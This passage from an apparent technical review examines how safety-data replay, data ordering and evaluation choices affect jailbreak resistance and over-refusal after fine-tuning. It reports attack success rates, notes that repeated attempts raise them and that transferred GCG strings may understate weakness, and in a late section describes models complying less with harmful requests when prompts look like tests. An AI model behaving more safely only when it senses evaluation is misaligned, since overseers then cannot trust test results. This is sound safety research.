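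Suppose that a customer has 10,000 task examples and the developer wants 10% replay but has only 300 safety examples, which must therefore repeat.

| Meaning of "10%" | Task examples used | Safety examples shown | Safety share of the mixture | Showings of each safety example per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a fixed total of 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 3.3 |
| A tenth of the total, with every task example kept | 10,000 | 1,111 | 10.0% | 3.7 |
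| A tenth of the task data, added on top | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 3.3 |

The definitions differ more at higher shares. If every task example is kept, 30% of the total means 4,286 safety examples, while 30% added on top means 3,000. Each of the 300 examples would appear about 14 times per pass in the first case and 10 times in the second.

If the developer adds safety data equal to 10% of the task data, the model would train on each safety example 10 times and each task example 3 times over three passes. It might then memorise the safety examples instead of learning a general rule. The developer could avoid this by showing each safety example once per pass, but safety data would then make up only 2.9% of the mixture.

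### How much to replay

Developers rarely release their safety data, so Fang and colleagues had each model generate its own. They told the model that it had refused a request on some topic, such as theft, and asked it to repeat the request. They then collected the model's answers to these requests. If a classifier labelled an answer unsafe, they told the model that the request was harmful and replaced the answer with the refusal it then wrote. The process took about 13 minutes on one high-end GPU.

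The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks and four safety tests. Replay made up 10% of the training data.

| Model | No replay | Generated data | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 43.4 |

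The generated data helped every model and usually lowered task accuracy by less than one point. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public original safety data. When that data was replayed, 0.6% of the model's answers were harmful, about the same as with the generated data.

Raising the share of replayed safety data from 10% to 30% often made the models less safe. For Llama 3 trained on GSM8K, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. When it was trained on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, they rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. Even the 8.07% rate was far below the 22.9% without replay.

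Fang and colleagues suggest that a large amount of safety data makes the model drift and blurs its sense of what to refuse. They did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. The model wrote the data itself, so the data should pull it away from its normal behaviour less than outside data would. Their own theory also gives no reason to expect a reversal. Training with a replay share of *r* is equivalent to minimising

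$$L_{\text{task}}+\frac{r}{1-r}\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The weight on replay rises from 0.11 when replayed data makes up 10% of the training mix to 0.43 when it makes up 30%, and the paper's upper bound on the loss of safety shrinks as this weight grows.

A change in the mix of easy and difficult examples is at least as plausible. Fang and colleagues call an example difficult if the model's first answer was unsafe, and they fill half of the replay data with difficult examples until those run out. For GSM8K, that takes about 360 difficult examples at a 10% share and 1,075 at 30%. Fewer than a tenth of the generated examples are difficult, so the 30% run would need a pool of more than 10,750. The method generates at most 19,456 requests before removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. If the difficult examples ran out, easy ones would have replaced them.

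The balance of easy and difficult examples could matter a great deal for Llama 3. On average, 5.0% of its answers were harmful when a 10% mixture left out the difficult examples, compared with 0.6% when the mixture included them with corrected answers. A 30% run with the same balance as the 10% run would show whether the amount of replay caused the worse result.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of replay. A little Aegis data sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With randomly chosen BeaverTails data, attack success rose as the data's share grew. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal, safer models generally refused more benign prompts.

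They blame noisy data for the BeaverTails result, and the evidence supports them. One BeaverTails answer labelled safe goes along with the idea of slipping an insect into someone's food. If a fixed fraction of the examples teaches the model to comply, adding more data adds more of those examples. Fang and colleagues had already removed the answers labelled unsafe, and the rest still did serious damage.

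Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chosen Aegis examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the model overfitted to them. This explanation is weaker, because adding examples can't reduce the number of topics covered. In the runs that used their ranking, a larger share also meant including lower-ranked examples, which correct fewer of the model's mistakes.

A 10% share of safety data is not a safe default for other projects. Fang and colleagues used a learning rate about a hundredth of that in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, so their models had less damage to repair. They also did not measure over-refusal, which was already high at a 9% safety share in Bianchi and colleagues' study.

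### Which safety examples to replay

DataRx ranks safety examples by how much they would correct the model's current behaviour. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, and averaged the model's internal activations for each group to get two reference points, *C*_refuse and *C*_comply. For a prompt *x* with answer *y* and activations *h*(*x*, *y*), the refusal score is

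$$R(x,y)=\cos\big(h(x,y),C_{\text{refuse}}\big)-\cos\big(h(x,y),C_{\text{comply}}\big)$$

averaged over the model's layers. An example's rank depends on the gap between the dataset's answer and the model's own:

$$\text{score}=R(x,y_{\text{dataset}})-R(x,y_{\text{model}})$$

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's more willing answer scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24. For the insect question, the dataset's answer scored −0.11 and the model's refusal scored 0.16, a gap of −0.27. Ranking by this gap therefore puts bad labels at the bottom, whereas scores such as the preference alignment margin can make them look like hard examples.

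The next table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, averaged over the seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. For the "balanced refusals" rows, Zhang and colleagues used an existing method that keeps only refusals of harmful prompts and spreads them evenly over types of harm.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
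| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

The choice of dataset mattered more than the ranking. Random Aegis examples beat the best BeaverTails examples on two of the three models. DataRx also considers only refusals of harmful prompts, and on BeaverTails, balanced refusals alone gave about two thirds to three quarters of DataRx's improvement over random selection. On the cleaner Aegis data, DataRx beat balanced refusals by only one to three points.

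Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that isolates difficulty better. They divided Aegis prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered harmfully, and used the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every prompt. On all three models, training on the prompts answered harmfully led to lower attack success than training on those already refused. The comparison did not include over-refusal, which rose when Gupta and colleagues concentrated on hard prompts.

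Easy examples can still have a large effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only harmful prompts that the original model already refused and benign prompts that it already answered. Training on them cut the success rate of attacks on Mistral to about 1%, from 52% before any fine-tuning. These replayed examples made up about 9% of the data, compared with 1% in DataRx. Difficulty may matter most when a developer can add only a few examples.

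### Removing task examples that do the most damage

A developer could also protect the model by leaving out some of the customer's data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this without adding any safety examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They measured each task example's gradient, the change to the model's weights that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. In each batch, they removed examples with unusually high or low loss, then trained on the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest in size to the median.

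They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows attack success rates and average task scores, both as percentages averaged over the training stages.

| Task data used | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: task score | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: task score | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Qwen3-4B: task score |
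|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 46.5 | 16.6 | 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 58.9 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 11.8 | 55.0 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2 | 60.9 | 18.3 | 46.4 | 6.0 | 58.1 |
| Low gradients | 8.4 | 60.1 | 13.3 | 44.5 | 3.0 | 56.3 |

Selecting examples with moderate gradients produced much safer models than random selection, with similar or better task scores. Examples with low gradients were safer still but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and Bach and colleagues recommend moderate gradients as the default. In a separate test on general instructions alone, examples with the largest gradients were the worst choice, giving Qwen2.5-7B an attack success rate of 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for random examples and 5.8% for those with moderate gradients.

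Gradient size is a poor measure of difficulty, though. When Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 of the general instructions, the examples with large gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for moderate gradients and 202 for small ones. Many of the large-gradient examples were simple classification questions that the model could probably answer, but it would have written a full explanation where the dataset's answer was one word.

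Answer length may also affect gradient size directly. If the loss is an average over an answer's tokens and the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out in a long answer. This alone would make the gradient of an 11.5-token answer about four times as large as that of a 202-token one. The actual difference was about twelvefold, so mismatched style or content probably contributed too. Selecting examples by answer length might therefore give some of the same benefit without computing gradients, which added about 50% to training time.

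Limiting the size of each update was much less effective. With the best limit, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded 31.2% of the time, so both the content of the removed examples and the size of the updates they cause seem to matter. Bach and colleagues did not measure over-refusal or combine their method with replay.

### Similarity between safety data and task data

Safety training can be less durable when its data resembles the later fine-tuning task. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes an experiment that trained Llama 2 base models on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. These examples were either the most similar to a later task, the least similar, or chosen at random, with similarity measured using the model's internal activations. After the later fine-tuning, attack success was up to 10.33 points higher for models whose safety data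 was most similar to the task. The paper suggests that safety training on a narrow range of data is easier to undo.

Replayed safety examples may work better when they resemble the task data. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite safety examples in the format and style of each task. With Aegis data, rewriting lowered average attack success from 7.5% to 6.1% on Llama 3, from 13.8% to 9.6% on Qwen2.5 and from 37.8% to 30.1% on Mistral. Rewriting helped far more with BeaverTails data, but there it may also have replaced some bad answers.

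The two results are compatible. A similar task may overwrite what the safety examples taught if the model trains on it afterward. When both are in the same run, the model can't use their shared format to tell them apart. Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones have a similar effect in refusal training.

Rewriting safety examples in the style of the fine-tuning task did not help with every task. Mixing in random Aegis examples cut the success rate of attacks on Mistral from 90.3% to 27.9% after training on GSM8K, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% after training on code. With examples rewritten in the style of the coding task, the rate was 83.3%. Developers therefore need to test replay on each type of task.

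### Replay across a sequence of tasks

Developers often fine-tune a model on several tasks in turn. Ung and colleagues found that the order of safety and capability training affects how much safety the model retains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then studied the order of the later tasks, training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Python code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders, with and without replay. During each task they mixed in the same 500 WildJailbreak examples: 350 plain harmful prompts with refusals and 150 adversarial benign prompts with helpful answers.

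Both models became less safe in every task order without replay, but ended up safer than they were originally in every order with replay. The table groups the final attack success rates by the last task, and each figure is the average of two orders.

| Last task | Mistral: no replay | Mistral: replay | Llama 3: no replay | Llama 3: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 6.5% | 47.7% | 1.0% |
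| German summaries | 68.1% | 7.5% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 8.3% | 22.1% | 1.5% |

Averaged over all six task orders, replay lowered attack success by 61 points on Mistral and 32 on Llama 3. It also reduced the effect of task order. The gap in attack success between the best and worst orders was 18 points on Mistral and 33 on Llama 3 without replay, and less than 3 points on either model with it.

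Replay therefore reduced attack success most in the task orders that would otherwise have been worst. On Llama 3, the reduction ranged from 17.5 to 51 points depending on the order. Replay brought attack success close to zero in every order, so much of this variation reflects how high it was without replay. A developer who uses replay can probably choose the task order for reasons other than safety.

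The replay in these runs combined two training signals. One is ordinary SFT on the replay answers, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call exposure. The other is distillation, which trains the model to give each possible next word nearly the same score as the original model did. They tested both signals together, each one alone, and neither on three of the six orders. The OR-Bench columns use a hard subset of the benchmark's benign prompts, and all figures are percentages.

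| Replay signal | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama 3: over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| None | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
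| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Exposure made the models safest but also made them refuse many more benign prompts. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral still tended to answer harmful requests and Llama 3 still tended to refuse difficult benign ones. Distillation is therefore a good choice only if the developer was happy with how the original model behaved.

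The two signals also interact. On Mistral, exposure raised over-refusal on XSTest by 25 points without distillation and by 9 points with it. Task scores were similar with every replay signal.

Raising the share of benign replay examples reduced over-refusal but increased attack success. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with both signals on two of the orders and raised the benign share of the 500 replay examples from 30% to 50%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

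All of these runs shuffled the replay examples into each task's data, so they don't show whether it is better to spread replay out or save it for the end. Each safety example appears three times during each of the three tasks, for a total of nine. A fair comparison would train on each one nine times after the last task. The resulting model might be safer, since no later task could overwrite what it learned from them, but it would have no protection between tasks.

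## Testing whether an order or mixture works

A better safety score after a change in the order or mixture of training data may be due to luck, or to something else that changed in the same run. A developer can rule out many of these explanations by planning the comparison before training, and a reader can check whether a published paper took the same precautions.

### Choosing the comparison runs

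The basic rule is to change one thing at a time. Testing a method that changes several things at once, such as Staged-Competence, therefore takes three more runs besides the ordinary shuffle. Kumar and colleagues did not try any of these three.

| Comparison run | What it shares with the new method | What it means if the new method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | The examples and the number of training steps | The package as a whole works |
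| Weighted shuffle | Also how often each example appears | Proportion alone does not explain the gain |
| Random ranks | The stages, growing pools and new reference models | The difficulty scores matter |
| Hard first | Everything except the direction, with each example appearing equally often | Easy examples need to come first |

Every run should have the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, and a developer should log how often each example actually appears in training. The developer should also tune the baseline as much as the new method. Kumar and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven stages and chose three using validation data, which kept the choice separate from the final test. However, they did not tune the standard DPO baseline.

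Researchers also need to choose the stopping point in advance. If five saved versions of a model differ only by independent noise, the best will look about 1.2 standard deviations better than average. Gupta and colleagues chose their halfway cutoff after looking at the distribution of difficulty, so new runs with the same cutoff would be more convincing.

### What three seeds can show

Kumar and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. On AdvBench, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 45.9% ± 10.3 of the time after standard DPO, 41.2% ± 2.9 after fixed sorting and 9.7% ± 4.2 after Staged-Competence. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs. For two methods with *n* runs each, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

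$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

For fixed sorting, this gives √((10.3² + 2.9²)/3), or about 6.2 points. The intervals below come from Welch's t-test, which allows for the small number of runs and for unequal variances across methods.

| Compared with standard DPO | Reduction in harmful answers | Standard error | Reduction ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sorting | 4.7 points | 6.2 | 0.8 | −19 to 28 |
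| Staged-Competence | 36.2 points | 6.4 | 5.6 | 14 to 58 |

On this test, fixed sorting could plausibly have made Qwen much safer or much less safe. Staged-Competence almost certainly helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Three runs are also too few to estimate the variation between runs well. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so the smaller measured value for fixed sorting is weak evidence that sorting makes training more stable.

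The results for fixed sorting are clearer on the other two models. On the same test, fixed sorting reduced harmful answers from 15.6% ± 1.0 to 8.5% ± 0.3 on Llama and from 2.1% ± 0.2 to 0.6% ± 0.2 on Yi, gaps of about 12 and 9 standard errors. It won on all nine combinations of model and test, but these results are not independent, because the three tests for each model used the same trained copies. If sorting had no effect, the probability of it winning every comparison by chance would be 1 in 512 with nine independent comparisons, but 1 in 8 with three.

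A small test set adds another source of error. If an attack succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 requests and 2.5 with 400. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs with identical settings whose refusal rates after an attack were 20% and 40%. The test had only ten prompts, so the difference was two answers. More prompts would reduce this error, but only more training runs can show how much the models vary from run to run.

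### Shuffle order as a source of noise

Even a random order can affect the result more than simple theory suggests. Suppose that the steps are small enough for each example's gradient to stay nearly constant. Plain gradient descent applies every gradient in full, so reordering the same examples barely changes the total. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, instead moves the model by a running average of recent gradients. In a simplified version that leaves out AdamW's other adjustments, the share of the gradient from step *r* that has reached the model by step *K* is

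$$1-\beta_1^{K-r+1}$$

Here β₁ is the optimiser's memory setting, which is unrelated to the β in DPO. After 16 steps with β₁ at 0.9, the optimiser has applied 81.5% of the first gradient but only 10% of the last. Later steps apply the rest, unless training stops. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this memory makes order effects over a short stretch of training proportional to the learning rate rather than to its square.

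Sweeney also measured how often this noise could reverse a comparison. Llama-3.2-1B trained on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30, with 25 random orders of each. The table shows the difference in loss on held-out text and how often a comparison based on one run of each mixture pointed the wrong way. The last column applies Sweeney's formula for the number of runs that would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

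$$n\ge 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Δ is the true difference between the mixtures and σ is the standard deviation between random orders.

| Learning rate | Average difference in loss | Standard deviation | Wrong direction | Runs needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

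Shuffle order can therefore make one mixture look better than another when the true difference is small. At the highest learning rate, a single comparison identified the better mixture only slightly more often than chance. The same formula implies that detecting the 4.7-point gap for fixed sorting in the Qwen results would take about 41 runs per method. Three runs per method would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. Both estimates are slightly too low because the formula assumes that the standard deviation is known.

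A deliberate order may still have an effect. Sweeney's analysis suggests that order effects partly cancel over a long run when the data is independently reshuffled, whereas a consistent order can repeatedly push the model in the same direction. A sorted run could therefore differ from shuffled runs by more than shuffled runs differ from one another. However, Sweeney measured loss over short fine-tuning runs, so the size of the effect on refusals is unknown.

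### When the scoring rule creates the effect

Training order can also have a real effect without improving the model. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with two conflicting answer conventions. Half of the problems had the usual answer and half had the usual answer plus one. Chen then scored the model on 200 new problems under each convention.

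| Training order | Scored by the usual answer | Scored by the answer plus one | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 31.0% | 21.8% | 52.8% |
| All usual answers, then all shifted ones | 6.7% | 44.5% | 51.3% |

The order mainly changed which convention the model used, but scoring under either convention alone makes it seem to have changed the model's ability by more than 20 points. Chen puts this effect at 12.29 times the noise level, compared with 0.15 in the same test with no conflict between the halves. But the model solved about as many problems in both cases. The part of the effect due to which convention the model used cancels exactly when either answer counts. The choice of neutral rule still matters, since another rule, which credited only the convention the model used more successfully on each problem, left an effect of 4.65 times the noise level.

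The learning rate schedule also determined how much of the order effect remained, as in Luo and colleagues' pretraining runs. Chen tried ten arrangements of the data under two schedules. Across eight of the arrangements, the share of solved problems answered under the second convention varied by 4 points when the learning rate fell to zero and by 22 points when it stayed constant.

Chen's first attempt found no order effect because the model had hardly learned the second convention. The effect appeared with more data and more training passes. A developer should check that the safety data changed the model's behaviour before concluding that its order doesn't matter.

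In safety training, a test that counts only refusals as safe has a similar problem. A schedule that ends on flat refusals may score better than one that ends on safe, helpful answers, even if neither model gives more harmful answers. A schedule can also lower attack success simply by making the model refuse more of everything. A standard measure from signal-detection theory helps to separate this from a better ability to recognise harm:

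$$d'=z(\text{share of harmful prompts refused})-z(\text{share of benign prompts refused})$$

The function *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher *d*′ means the model separates harmful from benign prompts better, regardless of how readily it refuses overall. The next table shows *d*′ calculated from WildJailbreak results in Gupta and colleagues (Llama 3 8B) and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Llama 2 7B), counting every harmless answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

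| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal, adversarial | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 11.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, random half plus benign prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, hardest half plus benign prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, no safety data | 71.0% | 0.8% | 1.86 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful safety data only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 2.77 |
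| Llama 2 7B, all four kinds of prompt | 1.7% | 1.6% | 4.26 |

By this measure, both Llama 3 mixtures mainly made the model refuse more, without making it better at telling the prompts apart. The hardest half made it somewhat worse at this. The full WildJailbreak mixture produced a large improvement that a general increase in refusals can't explain. The highest value is imprecise because it depends on about four refused prompts out of 250, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

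### Attacks and the number of attempts

A transferred attack takes a prompt built against one model and uses it on another. It takes less compute than rebuilding the attack for every trained model, but it may fail only because training has moved the new model away from the old one. This matters for Staged-Competence, which allows more movement than standard DPO. On Qwen, the success rate of transferred GCG strings fell from 31.6% with standard DPO to 13.4% with Staged-Competence, about twice the average drop for the three attacks that adapted to each model. These are different kinds of attack, so the comparison is only suggestive. Rerunning GCG against each trained model would show how much of the larger drop came from the transfer.

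The best attack can also differ between almost identical models. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates on each of their models. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training order, and in 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. An evaluator who picks the strongest attack on the baseline and reuses it on the new model may therefore underestimate the new model's weaknesses.

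Each model should face the same number of attempts. If an attack has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose a new schedule cuts *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 5% to 1%. With one attempt per request, the success rate falls by four fifths. With 100 independent attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one success falls only from 99% to 63%, so the same model looks much less secure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 50 undisguised harmful requests on Llama 2 7B. A language-model judge found no successes with one attempt per request, but found successes on half of the requests with 100 attempts each.

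Testing each prompt only once also gives a noisy measure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time on average at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Results would be easier to compare across papers if researchers tested each prompt several times and reported both the average success rate and the share of prompts with at least one success.

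### Checking automatic judges against people

Judges can disagree widely about whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translated requests into less common languages. They measured a 96.0% success rate with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that followed a written scoring guide. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

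Even an equally accurate judge can favour one method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

$$m=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The systems would appear to differ by 14 points although they are equally safe.

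A new training order could cause this kind of error by changing the style of the answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine safety classifiers for a "refusal-cue shortcut" by adding sentences such as "This topic involves safety considerations" to harmful answers and counting how often the label changes to harmless. If the new order makes a model add such sentences without removing the harmful content, a classifier with this weakness would overstate the gain in safety.

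Kumar and colleagues argue that their reported gains are conservative because their judge tends to miss harmful answers and standard DPO produced more of them. This is true if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers for every method. But in their human check, 13% of the answers the judge called safe were harmful, and 1% of those it called unsafe were harmless. If those percentages instead held for every method, the average rate of harmful answers would be about 33% for standard DPO and 22% for Staged-Competence, and the gap would shrink from 13.6 points to 11.7. Staged-Competence would still be better, but both models would be considerably less safe than reported. Measuring the judge's agreement with humans separately for each method would help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

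Chang and colleagues' judge, WildGuard, made the opposite mistake and missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowered the average rate of non-refusal from 52.8% to 27.8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds accuracy close to chance on answers to attacks. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample contained many difficult cases, and accuracy on all answers would probably be higher. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed, so adding more judges is a poor substitute for human labels.

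A good check would have people label a sample of answers without knowing which training method was used or how the judge labeled each answer. The sample should cover every combination of method and attack, including answers the judge labeled safe.

### Benign prompts, later fine-tuning and recognised tests

Over-refusal tests need both plain and adversarial benign prompts. Plain prompts alone would have missed nearly all of the over-refusal caused by training on WildJailbreak's harmful-only data.

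If customers will fine-tune the model, the developer should test it again after harmless fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues' models performed similarly on music until they were trained on chemistry, and differences between safety schedules might also appear only after further training. The developer should repeat this fine-tuning with several seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of general instructions, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. The developer should compare each version's final safety as well as how much safety it lost, because a version that starts out less safe has less safety to lose.

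A model may also behave more safely when a prompt looks like a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the range that most studies of training order use. The best model scored 0.714 at distinguishing test conversations from real ones, where chance is 0.5 and people score 0.819. Models with up to two billion parameters were close to chance. Some of the apparent skill was sensitivity to format. When test-style formatting no longer matched the purpose of the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

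Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its answer lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. That 4.8-point change is larger than the average gain from fixed sorting, so a schedule that made a model more sensitive to signs of a test could look safer without being safer in use. Telling models that the situation was real lowered compliance further, to 12.2%, so they may have been responding to a more serious tone as much as to the idea of a test. A developer can check for both effects by giving every version of the model the same requests in a benchmark format, as ordinary user messages, and with an explicit mention of grading. If the gap between two schedules stays about the same in all three formats, test recognition is unlikely to explain it.

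### Diagnosing an unexpected result

| Symptom | Possible explanations | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| One sorted run beats one shuffled run | A real gain or a lucky seed | Repeat both with enough seeds to detect a gap of that size |
| A growing pool beats ordinary shuffling | Order or extra showings of easy examples | Shuffle the data but keep each example's number of showings |
| The gain appears when a new stage begins | Harder data or a new reference model | Assign examples to stages at random |
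| An order helps in one paper but not in another | Different data or different learning-rate schedules | Run both orders under both schedules |
| The gain appears at only one saved checkpoint | A temporary benefit or a convenient choice | Test the same checkpoint in new runs |
| Attack success falls and over-refusal rises | Better recognition of harm or more refusals of every kind | Compare *d*′, or compare attack success at equal over-refusal |
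| Over-refusal is low on XSTest but high in use | Unusual users or a test without adversarial benign prompts | Test benign prompts that look like jailbreaks |
| Transferred attacks fail but rebuilt ones succeed | Greater resistance or movement away from the source model | Rebuild the same attack for each model, with equal attempts |
| Two judges disagree about which schedule is safer | A change in harm or a change in style | Have people label answers from each schedule blind |
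| The gain disappears after harmless fine-tuning | Fragile safety training or a bad fine-tuning seed | Repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds for each version |
| The gain shrinks on prompts that look like ordinary messages | Test recognition or sensitivity to format | Vary the format and the mention of grading separately |
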